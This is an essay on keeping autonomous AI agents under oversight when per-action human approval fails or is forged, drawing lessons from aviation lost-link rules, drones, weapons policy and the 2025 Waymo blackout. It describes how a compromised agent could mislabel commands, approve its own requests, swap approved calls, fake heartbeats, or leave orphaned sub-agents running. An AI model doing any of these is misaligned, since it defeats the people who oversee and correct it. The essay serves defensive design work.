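# Overseeing autonomous AI agents when per-action approval fails or is forged

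## How per-action approval works and how it fails

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, which is roughly how Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines the term. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, an agent can run code, call other programs over a network or send messages. It works in a loop in which a language model receives a description of the current situation, picks an action, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and picks again. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as the backbone of the whole system. The agent is autonomous to the extent that it repeats the loop without a person stepping in.

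A model cannot act on the world by itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the model from the harness, which is the software that supplies its tools, memory and credentials; from the environment in which its actions take effect; and from the person or institution whose authority it uses. This distinction matters for oversight because most of the controls are in the harness. One agent may be able to delete a database without approval, while another built on the same model must ask first.

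Per-action approval is a rule that an agent may take a consequential action only after a reviewer has accepted that particular action. Consequential actions are ones that spend money, destroy data, contact outsiders or are hard to undo. Reading a log file usually isn't consequential. The approval channel is everything that carries the request to the reviewer and the answer back. Channels break, and people tamper with them, so somebody has to decide beforehand what the agent may do when that happens.

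In an invented example, an agent maintains an online shop's servers overnight. It restarts stalled services, clears full disks, adds machines when traffic rises and rolls back faulty updates. It sends about 30 approval requests an hour to one on-call engineer, who can handle 40 an hour, or one every 90 seconds. Real products work much like this. *Run modes* describes one from Microsoft, an agent that looks after systems on the company's Azure cloud. In its default mode, the agent might find that an application is running slowly because it is short of memory, propose a restart, warn of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and show an administrator Approve and Deny buttons.

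### One restart, step by step

At 2:00 the shop's agent finds the checkout service running short of memory and proposes a restart. The proposal is a structured call containing a tool name and arguments such as the service's name. Restarts are on the harness's list of actions that need approval, so the harness holds the call. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for agents inside companies, the system then saves the call with its parameters and a risk assessment, sends a request to the approver and pauses that task. The agent can work on other tasks in the meantime.

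The list can have gaps. Microsoft shows its approval buttons only for operations on cloud infrastructure, and the same agent sends emails and posts chat messages without them unless the customer adds further checks. Even with a complete list, the reviewer judges actions one at a time. Suppose the shop's agent copies the customer database into a temporary folder at 1:00 and makes the folder public at 2:00. An engineer could reasonably approve either request alone. To catch such combinations, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing the reviewer the original restriction next to the combined effect of the steps so far, neither of which appears in ordinary approval prompts.

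Next, a description of the action appears on the engineer's phone. Many coding agents write this description themselves, as Weng points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes* (2026), so an agent under an attacker's control can describe a restart when the command actually deletes the backups. An attacker can gain that control by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. A cruder trick is to pad the command with harmless text until the dangerous part drops off the screen. Displays can also mislead without an attacker. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a request to run a script named setup.py, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

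The engineer now decides. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed reference architecture, the approver can allow, deny, modify or ask for more evidence. The approver has a deadline and works from a review package that nobody can change after it is sent. Most failures at this step are human. The engineer may be asleep, busy with another incident, or without the authority to decide. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an insurance case in which a junior underwriter approves a policy carrying $8.2 million of exposure. The approval is recorded and the underwriter has valid access to the system, but only a senior colleague may commit the company to that much.

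The engineer's answer can be lost on its way back if the connection drops, so Cloudflare's guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* tells developers on the company's platform to store pending approvals where they will survive a disconnection. Someone or something other than the engineer can also answer. If the approval page accepts any click from the engineer's laptop, and the agent can operate that laptop, the agent can approve its own requests.

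At execution, the harness loads the saved call and runs it. A compromised agent may swap in a different call under the approval it just obtained. Even if the call stays the same, conditions may change before it runs, a failure that *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls "stale consent". Suppose the engineer approves the restart at 2:00, when two copies of the checkout service are running and either can carry the load. By 2:10 the other copy has crashed, and the approved restart takes the shop offline. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* describes a similar insurance case, in which a senior underwriter approves a policy knowing of three exceptions, then an inspection firm reports a fourth, so the approval no longer fits the policy. Stale consent is more likely when an agent keeps working while it waits, since its own later actions can change the conditions the approver assumed.

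### A missing answer and a false one

Most of these failures are either disrupted channels or spoofed approvals. A channel is disrupted when it is down, too slow or overloaded, so no usable answer arrives in time. An approval is spoofed when someone forges it, replays an earlier one, or obtains it by showing the reviewer something other than what will run. Stale consent belongs with spoofed approvals even when nobody meant any harm, because the recorded approval does not cover the action about to happen.

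Approval can be slow even when the engineer has time to spare, because requests bunch. The engineer can review forty requests an hour, so thirty requests an hour leave a quarter of the engineer's time free. If requests arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution with a ninety-second average, as queueing theory usually assumes, the average time from request to answer is 1/(40 − 30) of an hour, or six minutes. At 38 requests an hour, it is 1/(40 − 38) of an hour, or thirty minutes. At 45, the engineer can't keep up, and the backlog grows by an average of five requests every hour. A fault that hits many servers at once tends to increase the number of requests, so approval slows down on the nights when the shop most needs it.

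How long an approval can wait depends on the action. In one of Cloudflare's timeout examples, an expense claim can wait seven days, and a related example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24. Approval to fix a checkout service that is running out of memory can wait only minutes.

Per-action approval also fails when an engineer approves requests without reading them. This failure fits neither family, because the channel works, the display is accurate and the answer is authentic, but nobody has reviewed the action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the busier reviewer is clicking out of habit and lets a malicious one through. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, describe users becoming "OK-button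 machines", and most of the paid testers in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) let a dangerous command through. An engineer who stops reading can answer in two seconds, so the backlog disappears and the channel looks healthier. Sending fewer requests might help, but longer deadlines and better signatures on the answers don't.

Silence and a false "yes" need different responses. The harness can detect for certain that no answer has come, and the remaining decisions are how long to hold the action and what the agent may do meanwhile. The missing answer at 2:00 is no reason to doubt the approvals the engineer gave at 1:00.

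A suspect approval casts doubt on others, including earlier ones, because whatever produced it may have produced them too. Suppose that at 3:00 the engineer notices a deletion that ran at 2:15 and denies approving it. If an intruder could have been in the channel since 1:00, about sixty approvals are in doubt. Someone must check the many actions that have already run, and the harness should hold those that are approved but have not run yet. A fresh answer through the same channel would be just as suspect, so someone has to reach the engineer by another route.

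Confusing a failed approval process with a forged approval causes harm either way. An operator who mistakes a forgery for a glitch will restart the approval service and keep acting on the forged answers. One who mistakes a dead phone battery for an intrusion will halt the night's work and audit sixty harmless restarts while the checkout stays down. Both problems can also occur at once, because an attacker who blocks the engineer's real answer can more easily supply a false one.

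### Rules for the meantime

Fallback oversight is the set of rules and mechanisms that govern an agent while nobody can rely on per-action approval. For the shop, it could be a single rule that after ten minutes without an answer, the agent may only read logs and page a second engineer.

A more permissive fallback lets the agent act without fresh approval inside an action envelope, a set of actions that people have authorised in advance, with limits on target, amount, rate and time. The shop's owners might let the agent restart any of four web servers, one at a time, at most three times an hour, until 7:00. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that agents normally work this way, doing routine tasks inside a "declared envelope", with people available when their judgement would change the outcome. An envelope for an outage is harder to write, since there may be nobody to ask when the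 agent reaches a limit.

Limits of this kind need an enforcement point, which is a component outside the agent that every consequential action must pass through and that can refuse the action. In the shop, a gateway holds the server passwords and the agent has none, so the agent can restart a server only through the gateway. Weng puts a mediator in this position and acknowledges that the guarantee fails if the agent finds any way around it. An instruction to ask first is not an enforcement point, because a model that an attacker has redirected may disregard it. Approval is also different from permission. Microsoft treats them as separate conditions, so an approved restart still fails if the agent has no access to the server.

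When a request has no valid decision, the gateway can either refuse the action (fail closed) or let it proceed (fail open). For example, if nobody answers a request to restart the checkout service within ten minutes, the restart goes ahead only if the gateway fails open. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of permission systems for agents, count failing closed among the long-established principles of access control, and several new designs for agents follow it. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a rejected action stops, and an action whose request times out either stops or stays on hold. *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for evaluating company agents, also accepts milder responses such as escalating the request or narrowing the action.

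The distinction between failing closed and failing open can blur. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a support agent deals with a customer who has two orders and has mentioned cancelling only one. The agent asks a colleague a question, with a default answer that applies if nobody replies in time. Regardless of how its designers describe it, the system fails closed if the default is to cancel nothing and fails open if the default is to cancel both orders.

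People decide in advance to allow the actions inside an envelope, so such an action is not a case of failing open, even though nobody approves it at the time. Failing closed does not guarantee safety, since a shop loses money all night if nobody repairs its broken checkout.

### Why approval persists, and for which actions

Despite the many ways approval can fail, Wang and colleagues found it in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined in April 2026. Their main explanation is that intent starts with the user. An instruction like "fix this bug" leaves out much of what determines whether a given step is acceptable, and no model can infer context that nobody gave it. They add that the instructions planted to manipulate an agent may also manipulate a second model that judges its actions. These seem to be good reasons to keep people involved somewhere, but they are weaker reasons to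 ask a person about every step.

Wang and colleagues also wrote that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. That claim has been harder to maintain since August 2026, when Anthropic made an automated check the default replacement for most approval prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, on individual and team plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and such changes are a large part of the shop agent's job.

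Recent guidance expects approval to cover only selected actions. In the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them, and should instead make decisions at defined points based on risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They cite a Singapore government framework with four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries set by the user. Anthropic similarly warned in its February study that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety, and that it matters more whether a person is in a position to intervene. Anthropic sells agents and gains from fewer interruptions, so its view alone would be weak evidence, but the Singapore document had more than a hundred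 contributors from 13 countries, many from outside AI companies.

For the shop, restarts and disk clean-ups could move into an envelope, which would cut requests from thirty an hour to five and give the engineer time to read them. But those five are the database deletions and changes to payment settings, and a lost or forged answer to one of them does far more damage than a missed restart.

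## What aircraft, drones and robotaxis do when contact is lost

Pilots have long had a version of the shop agent's problem. A pilot flying through cloud needs a controller's permission to take a route, change altitude or begin an approach, and the radio sometimes fails. An aircraft can't stop and wait for a repair, so regulators had to decide in advance what the pilot should do. Drone operators and robotaxi companies have since had to decide the same thing for vehicles with nobody at the controls. They settle on a lost-link procedure, which is what the vehicle will do if it loses contact with its controller.

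### A pilot without a radio

A pilot who can't see the ground or other aircraft flies under instrument flight rules. Air traffic control gives this pilot a clearance, which is permission to fly a stated route at a stated altitude up to a point called the clearance limit. The pilot needs a new clearance to go further. *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, quotes the federal rule for a pilot who can no longer talk to the controller.

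If the radio fails in weather clear enough to fly by sight, or the weather clears later, the pilot must continue by sight and land as soon as practicable. The other rules apply to a pilot who remains in cloud.

The pilot follows the route in the last clearance. A pilot flying a vector, which is a heading the controller assigns until the aircraft joins its route, goes straight to the point or route the vector was leading to. If the controller had not assigned a route, the pilot flies the one the controller said to expect or, if there was none, the one filed in the flight plan.

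The pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the one the controller last assigned, the minimum for instrument flight on that stretch of the route, and any altitude the controller said to expect later. The required altitude can change from one stretch to the next because the minimum rises over high ground.

A controller who clears an aircraft only part of the way may also give a time at which to expect further clearance. If an approach to the airport begins at the clearance limit, the point to which the aircraft was cleared, a pilot who loses contact starts down as close as possible to that time. If the controller gave no time, the pilot uses the estimated time of arrival, worked out from the flight plan. If no approach begins at the clearance limit, the pilot leaves it at the time the controller gave, or on arrival if there was none. The pilot then flies to a point where an approach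 begins and starts down as close as possible to the estimated time of arrival.

In an invented example, a flight leaves at 9:00 with a filed flying time of 70 minutes, so it should arrive at 10:10. The controller has cleared it through point ALPHA to a clearance limit, BRAVO, at 6,000 feet, and has told the pilot to expect 5,000 feet later and further clearance at 9:50. The approach begins at a third point, CHARLIE. At 9:08 the aircraft is in cloud, on a vector towards ALPHA, when the radio fails.

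| Time | What the pilot does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 9:08 | Flies straight to ALPHA at 6,000 feet | The vector led to ALPHA; 6,000 is higher than the expected 5,000 and the local minimum of 4,000 |
| 9:20 | Takes the assigned route from ALPHA and climbs to 8,000 feet | Hills raise the minimum on this stretch to 8,000 |
| 9:35 | Descends to 6,000 feet | The minimum is 4,000 again, so the assigned altitude is the highest of the three |
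| 9:42 | Reaches BRAVO and circles | Further clearance was due at 9:50 |
| 9:50 | Leaves BRAVO for CHARLIE | The expected time has come |
| 9:58 | Reaches CHARLIE and circles | The estimated time of arrival is 10:10 |
| 10:10 | Begins the descent and approach | The estimated time of arrival has come |

The pilot circles for 20 minutes, though it looks wasteful, because controllers plan on a silent pilot following the rule. Arriving early could put the aircraft somewhere they don't expect it.

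If the radio were working, the pilot would need a controller's permission to go beyond BRAVO or start the approach. The rule grants that permission in advance, within limits on place, height and time, which makes the rule an action envelope. The envelope is narrow, and losing contact doesn't allow the pilot to choose a shorter route or a more convenient altitude.

Much of the envelope comes from the controller's earlier messages. While the radio works, the controller will normally call before 9:50, and gives that time partly in case no call comes. Each clearance therefore updates the fallback plan as well as the current one. In the shop, the engineer would have to answer a 2:00 request with "yes, and if you can't reach me at 2:30, do this."

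The FAA concedes that it is "virtually impossible" to write rules for every radio failure and expects pilots to use good judgement in cases the regulation doesn't cover. The pilot also decides whether the failure is an emergency and, if it is, may depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The pilot sets the aircraft's transponder, which answers radar signals, to code 7600, the signal for radio failure, and tries the previous frequency and other stations, all at once if possible. That much discretion is reasonable for a trained person whose own life is at risk aboard the aircraft, but it would be much less reasonable for an autopilot.

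### A drone without a pilot

A remotely piloted drone can keep flying normally after it loses the radio link that carries its commands. Because nobody is aboard to decide what to do, the crew has to load a complete plan before take-off. For a large drone, the plan typically sets a route, an altitude, a holding point where the drone circles in case the link returns, and a termination point where it comes down if nothing else works.

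Suppose a drone is inspecting a pipeline and its crew has set its lost-link plan to start after 30 seconds without a signal. The drone climbs to 3,000 feet, high enough to clear every obstacle on the way and perhaps to regain the signal. It then follows a route that avoids the nearest town and circles over a reservoir for 20 minutes. If the link returns, the crew takes over again. Otherwise, the drone flies to its home airfield and lands by itself. If it doesn't have enough fuel to do that, it heads for the termination point, a patch of empty ground where a crash is unlikely to hurt anybody.

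The pilot's rule has no equivalent of the termination point. Before take-off, the drone's owner accepts that the aircraft may be lost, which is easier with nobody on board, and picks the place where losing it would do the least damage.

Small consumer drones follow a simpler procedure, in which they climb to a preset height and fly straight back to where they took off. This works well over a field, but a drone whose owner set the height at 30 metres could hit a 40-metre mast on the way home.

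Larger drones have a related problem. A fallback plan loaded at 9:00 may be wrong by noon because the drone has moved, a storm has arrived, or the authorities have closed the airspace on the return route. A pilot's fallback plan stays current through ordinary conversation with the controller, but a drone's crew has to remember to update theirs while the link still works. Unlike a pilot in cloud, the crew can telephone air traffic control and explain what the drone is about to do.

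### What a weapon may do out of contact

An armed drone also raises the question of what it may attack while its operator can't reach it. In 2012, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Such weapons on uncrewed platforms had to be designed so that they wouldn't select and attack new targets by themselves if communications degraded or failed. People who write about this question often quote the sentence containing that rule, but the department cancelled that version of the directive in January 2023. Its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), doesn't contain the sentence.

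The closest rule in the 2023 text is a general one that applies whether or not the operator is in contact. Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do that, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. With the link down, it can only break off. An autonomous weapon that is still within its limits may keep choosing and attacking targets, so these limits are also an action envelope, with much higher stakes than the pilot's.

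Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, points out that the limit on area is new. He concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version, so his reading deserves some weight. He also notes that the department softened the testing requirement. Tests once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved as intended, and now they have to provide sufficient confidence that they will.

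Dropping the sentence about lost communications probably matters less than it seems. The department still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only what an operator has selected, so a drone built to start picking its own targets when an enemy jams its link would have an autonomous mode. Such drones are not banned outright, but most weapons with an autonomous mode need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The exceptions are mainly for defence against equipment such as incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

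Another change makes communications more important. The old version let an operator-supervised autonomous weapon defend a base without senior review only if people were there with it. Scharre explains that those people could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version drops that condition, and a remote operator depends on a link. The Department of Defense lists communications degradation, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, and it defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can step in even during a failure. It leaves designers to work out how operators would do so through a jammed link. The department also doesn't want every weapon to fail closed, because it says minimising failures doesn't mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

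All of this wording was due for replacement in 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum also directs the department to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command. A newer version may have replaced the 2023 text, so it is worth checking before relying on it.

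### The night the robotaxis waited

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had hundreds of driverless cars in the area. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and can usually cross without help. Sometimes, though, a car needs per-action approval. It asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and it fails closed, waiting where it is until somebody answers.

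Waymo (2026) described what happened in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At around 3 p.m. the company started bringing some cars back to its depots because its own buildings had lost power. At around 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and answers took longer. Some cars sat at dark intersections waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended rides and hurried to park the cars or call them back.

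The delays happened because there were more requests than Waymo's staff could answer promptly, so the channel was disrupted by overload. Waymo doesn't blame a broken connection. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from the days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A bigger fleet in a bigger outage sends many more requests at once, as the shop agent does when one fault hits many servers.

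Accounts of the blackout tend to confuse cars with stops. According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That averages nearly two stops per car, although some cars may have made none and others several. San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote in its summary of a 2 March 2026 city hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. Only about half that many were in the area, so that figure is evidently the number of stops.

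Not all of the 1,593 stops happened at dark signals. The commission counts any stop of at least two minutes in which a car needs outside help to proceed, and Waymo says its total also includes cars delayed by congestion, other people's erratic driving and ordinary waits behind other vehicles. Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of those crossings would have involved no long stop.

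More than 96% of the long stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, which is consistent with SFCTA's count of at least 63 retrievals, just under 4% of the 1,593 long stops. Some of the retrieved cars were already parked out of the way of traffic. First responders moved at least two cars.

On these figures most of the fleet coped, with a success rate of 96%, but a handful of cars still did serious harm. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

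The surge also slowed the hotline that police and firefighters use to reach Waymo. City officials complained at the hearing about slow and unreliable responses, which in one case took almost an hour. The same event that left cars stuck had overloaded the emergency number for getting them moved, and a backup channel is of little use if it gets overloaded whenever the main one does.

Waymo apologised at the hearing and has set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that it can react sooner than it did in December. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information, so they send fewer requests. In effect, this replaces approval of each crossing with an action envelope for a whole district, which staff switch on when the power fails. Waymo has also given its hotline dispatchers more training and created a system for handling the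 most urgent problems first.

Whether the new arrangement is safe depends partly on how useful the old checks were. Removing most of them adds very little risk if remote workers almost always told the cars to go ahead, but it could add a lot if they regularly stopped a car from pulling out in front of somebody. In its accounts of the blackout, Waymo doesn't say how often remote workers stopped a car. At the hearing the company also declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car, or when it would have more capacity, so outsiders can't judge how large an outage it could now handle. It told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address, which is hard to accept after a 40-minute ambulance delay.

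On 31 March 2026, an outage hit a second robotaxi service, run by the Chinese company Baidu in Wuhan. The confirmed cause is a "system failure", which could mean, for example, that the cars lost their connection, a central server crashed, or an update put the same fault into every vehicle. A better lost-link procedure would help with the first two, but it might not help with the third, because the fault might be in the software that runs the procedure. More specific explanations have been reported but not confirmed. Until an official account supports one of them, the outage is good evidence that a whole fleet can fail at once, but it offers little guidance on how cars should behave without a link.

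### Is a stopped car a safe car?

A minimal risk condition is the state a driverless car should reach when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. SAE International, an engineering society whose terms much of the car industry uses, defines it in standard J3016 as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The standard allows a car to pull off the road or stop in its own lane, so people disagree about whether a car that stops in the middle of a busy street should meet the definition, as it currently can.

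The case for letting a car in trouble stop in its lane is that it may be unable to do anything better. If its sensors are failing, crossing two lanes of traffic to reach the kerb could be more dangerous than stopping at once. Pulling over can be dangerous even when the car still drives. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, so she would have been better off if it had stayed in its lane.

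Critics reply that the definition covers little besides the risk of a crash. A stopped car at no risk of crashing may still block an ambulance, and the delay can kill the patient. A car stopped in a live lane can also cause crashes among drivers who swerve around it. Whether that risk is minimal depends on where the car stopped and what else it could have done.

The critics have the better argument about San Francisco. Most of the waiting cars were in working order, since they drove away once they could. A car that only lacks an answer can look for a parking space, so it seems fair to expect more of it than of a car with failed steering, which has few options.

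It is also doubtful that those cars had reached a minimal risk condition, even on the generous definition, because they were still waiting to continue their trips. By Waymo's account, they waited until a remote worker dealt with the request. The pilot's rule sets a time when each wait ends, so the pilot in the example leaves BRAVO at 9:50 whether or not anybody has called. A similar rule for a robotaxi might limit the wait at a dark signal to three minutes, after which the car would move to the nearest safe place to park. Choosing the limit would require data on how much harm a stopped car does with each extra minute, and Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic.

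## Why software agents cannot simply copy these procedures

Lost-link procedures work partly because of people outside the vehicle. Controllers can usually see a silent aircraft, know roughly what it will do next, and can move other traffic out of its way. A software agent that loses its approval channel gets none of this help unless somebody builds a system to provide it.

### What controllers do for a silent aircraft

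When a pilot sets the transponder to 7600, the controller can usually see both the radio failure and the aircraft's position. The FAA's manual for controllers, *Air Traffic Control* (2014), says that control is then based on "anticipated pilot actions". In the earlier example, controllers would expect the flight to leave BRAVO at 9:50 and would keep other aircraft off the path to CHARLIE.

The controller also tries to restore contact. The FAA's current *Chapter 10. Emergencies* suggests using emergency frequencies, navigation beacons that can carry a voice, and relay stations. If the pilot can hear but not speak, the controller can ask for a turn or a change in the transponder signal and watch for it on radar. If the request is to put the transponder on standby, the pilot has to leave it there long enough to show that the aircraft disappeared from the screen because the pilot complied.

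After five minutes without radio contact, the controller must treat the flight as suspicious and report it under the procedures for possible hijackings. This applies even if the aircraft is following its flight plan, since a hijacker could do the same.

Much of this depends on radar. If an aircraft is overdue and controllers aren't using radar to keep traffic apart, they must restrict or suspend any instrument flights it could affect. The restriction lasts until 30 minutes after a set time, such as the aircraft's estimated arrival. Normal traffic then resumes only if the other pilots or their companies agree. The FAA also warns pilots that an aircraft with a failed radio may be outside radar coverage, in a passage reproduced by the flight-training company Angle of Attack in *Transponder Operation During Two-way Communications Failure*.

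Drones have a separate code, 7400, which the FAA's *UAS Lost Link* (2016) added to the controllers' manual. A controller who sees it looks up that drone's lost-link procedure and coordinates with others so that the drone can carry it out. If the drone departs from its procedure, the rules for emergencies apply instead, according to PointSixtyFive's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, an online copy of the manual. Britain has also adopted the code. Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service, explains that British controllers would protect the route the crew described before take-off, but would treat a drone that strayed far from it as an unknown aircraft.

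### How quickly controllers can react

FAA researchers ran a simulation to find out how much time controllers need to clear a path (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020, *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements En Route Human-in-the-Loop*). Ten working controllers from seven facilities each managed the same block of high-altitude airspace through 14 scenarios of about half an hour each. A drone lost its link in 13 of the scenarios. In 12 of those it later turned onto a new route, and in the other it kept to its flight plan.

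The researchers varied two delays. The controller learned the drone's new route one or four minutes after the code 7400 appeared, and the drone turned two or four minutes after that. The researchers also varied how the controller received the route. The drone's pilot read it over the radio, a colleague handed over a printed copy, or it appeared on the screen for the controller to accept. In the radio and printed versions, the controller then had to type in the seven-part route so that the computer could alert neighbouring controllers.

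| How the route arrived | Average time to first entry | Average time to final entry | Average rating for overall safety, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, by radio | 105 seconds | 228 seconds | 7.7 |
| Printed copy | 43 seconds | 110 seconds | 8.7 |
| On screen | 58 seconds | 63 seconds | 9.4 |

Both times run from the moment the controller received the route. If a drone turns after two minutes, a controller who takes the average 228 seconds finishes entering the route almost two minutes after the turn. Controllers completed nearly all the entries within seven minutes, but the slowest took more than ten. Thompson and colleagues recommend that controllers get the route within two minutes and that the drone not turn for at least four minutes after that, or longer without automatic delivery. Even with automatic delivery, one controller never noticed the small marker announcing a new route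 and never entered the route.

The evidence for automatic delivery is stronger than the evidence for a four-minute delay. Controllers said they wanted more time before the turn, but with the longer delay they rated overall safety slightly lower (8.4 against 8.7) and their handling of the silent drone slightly higher (9.0 against 8.7). Some controllers found the traffic easier than real traffic, and they knew the delays in advance. Only one drone lost its link at a time. Aircraft came too close three times in the whole study, too few to compare the methods on actual safety, and the silent drone was never involved.

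One design choice is useful beyond aviation. The researchers had the drone turn at a named point on its existing route, because a controller can enter a known starting point immediately. A drone that turns after a set number of minutes could be in any of several places by then. *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2019), a companion study of traffic near airports, describes earlier exercises in which controllers cared more about knowing a drone's procedure than about what the procedure was, and wanted a small number of standard ones.

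### Seeing an agent that has gone quiet

An aircraft reflects radar whether or not anyone aboard cooperates, but a software agent gives off no comparable signal. Other people can see what it does only through records, and a compromised agent can falsify any record it writes itself. The nearest substitute for radar is logs that the agent can't edit. In the shop, the gateway should log every restart it lets through, and the cloud company should keep its own log of restarts so that an engineer can compare the two.

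Status reports can add to the logs but not replace them. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a draft standard (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), proposes that each agent send a regular "heartbeat", a short message showing that it is running. A status server marks the agent as unreachable after two and a half intervals without a heartbeat, which is 25 seconds for an agent that reports every ten seconds. The server keeps displaying the agent's last known task but labels it stale. An agent can also include a counter of completed steps, which helps the server detect a program that is running but stuck.

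This works well for agents that crash or hang. But Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised agent can keep sending well-formed heartbeats, so they propose showing reports from supervisors and other agents alongside the agent's own. An unreachable agent may also still be active if it has lost its connection to the status server but not to the customer database.

A silent aircraft's speed also limits how far it can have gone. An airliner flying at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute, so after five minutes it is within 40 nautical miles of its last radar position. In the same five minutes, an agent making 20 calls a second could make 6,000 calls to any systems that accept its credentials (passwords or digital keys).

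Rate limits can supply the missing bound on how much an agent does. If the gateway accepts one restart every five minutes, an engineer who has seen no logs for an hour knows that the agent has made at most about 12 restarts. A limit of 12 an hour is looser, since the agent could use all 12 in the first minute. The agent's credentials determine which systems it can reach.

Fuel also limits how long an aircraft can fly. The FAA has airports keep their runway lights on for a missing aircraft until somebody finds it or until 30 minutes after its fuel should have run out. An agent can run for as long as somebody pays for the computer, so people have to set a similar limit themselves.

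### Copies, sub-agents and orphans

Unlike an aircraft, an agent can start sub-agents to do parts of its work, and a company can run several copies of the same agent. If five copies are each allowed one restart every five minutes, together they can make 60 an hour, so the gateway has to count all their restarts against a shared limit. Each copy also needs its own identity, or the logs won't show which one acted. Under ASP, the status server rejects an agent's report about itself if the name on the report doesn't match the credential sent with it.

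An orphaned agent is one that keeps running after the person or agent responsible for it is gone. Suppose the shop's agent starts a sub-agent to clear old files from 40 servers, and the engineer then stops the first agent. The sub-agent is a separate program with its own credential, so it may keep deleting files.

Recursive shutdown means stopping an agent together with every agent it started, every agent those agents started, and so on. It requires a record, kept outside the agents, of which one started which. It is safer to block the creation of new agents first and then work through the record. Otherwise, if the engineer stops the sub-agents first, the main agent may treat them as crashed and start replacements, and if the engineer stops the main agent first, a sub-agent may start another just before it stops.

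A shutdown command has to reach its target, though, and a broken connection may be the original problem. Expiring credentials avoid this. Each sub-agent could have a 15-minute credential that the agent above it must keep renewing. But suppose the main agent renews its sub-agent's credential at 2:05 and then stops. The sub-agent can act until 2:20, and at 2:19 it can renew the credential of an agent below it until 2:34. Each further level can add almost another 15 minutes. Requiring each credential to expire no later than the one above it prevents these extensions. If the main agent's own credential expires at 2:20, it and all the agents below it lose access by then, however many levels there are.

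ASP's expiry rule does much less than this. After 24 hours of silence, the server may treat an agent as offline and discard its current status, but this doesn't stop the agent. An operator who quarantines a suspect agent may also withdraw the credential it uses to send reports. The agent can then no longer mislead the status server, but it keeps its access to everything else until somebody withdraws its other credentials. Gosmar and colleagues leave it to each company using the protocol to issue and withdraw credentials.

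### Nobody controls the whole sky

An air traffic controller can give instructions to every instrument flight in a sector, whoever owns the aircraft. The shop's agent works on a cloud company's servers, sends email through a second company and changes settings at a payment processor, and none of these three companies can give instructions to the other two.

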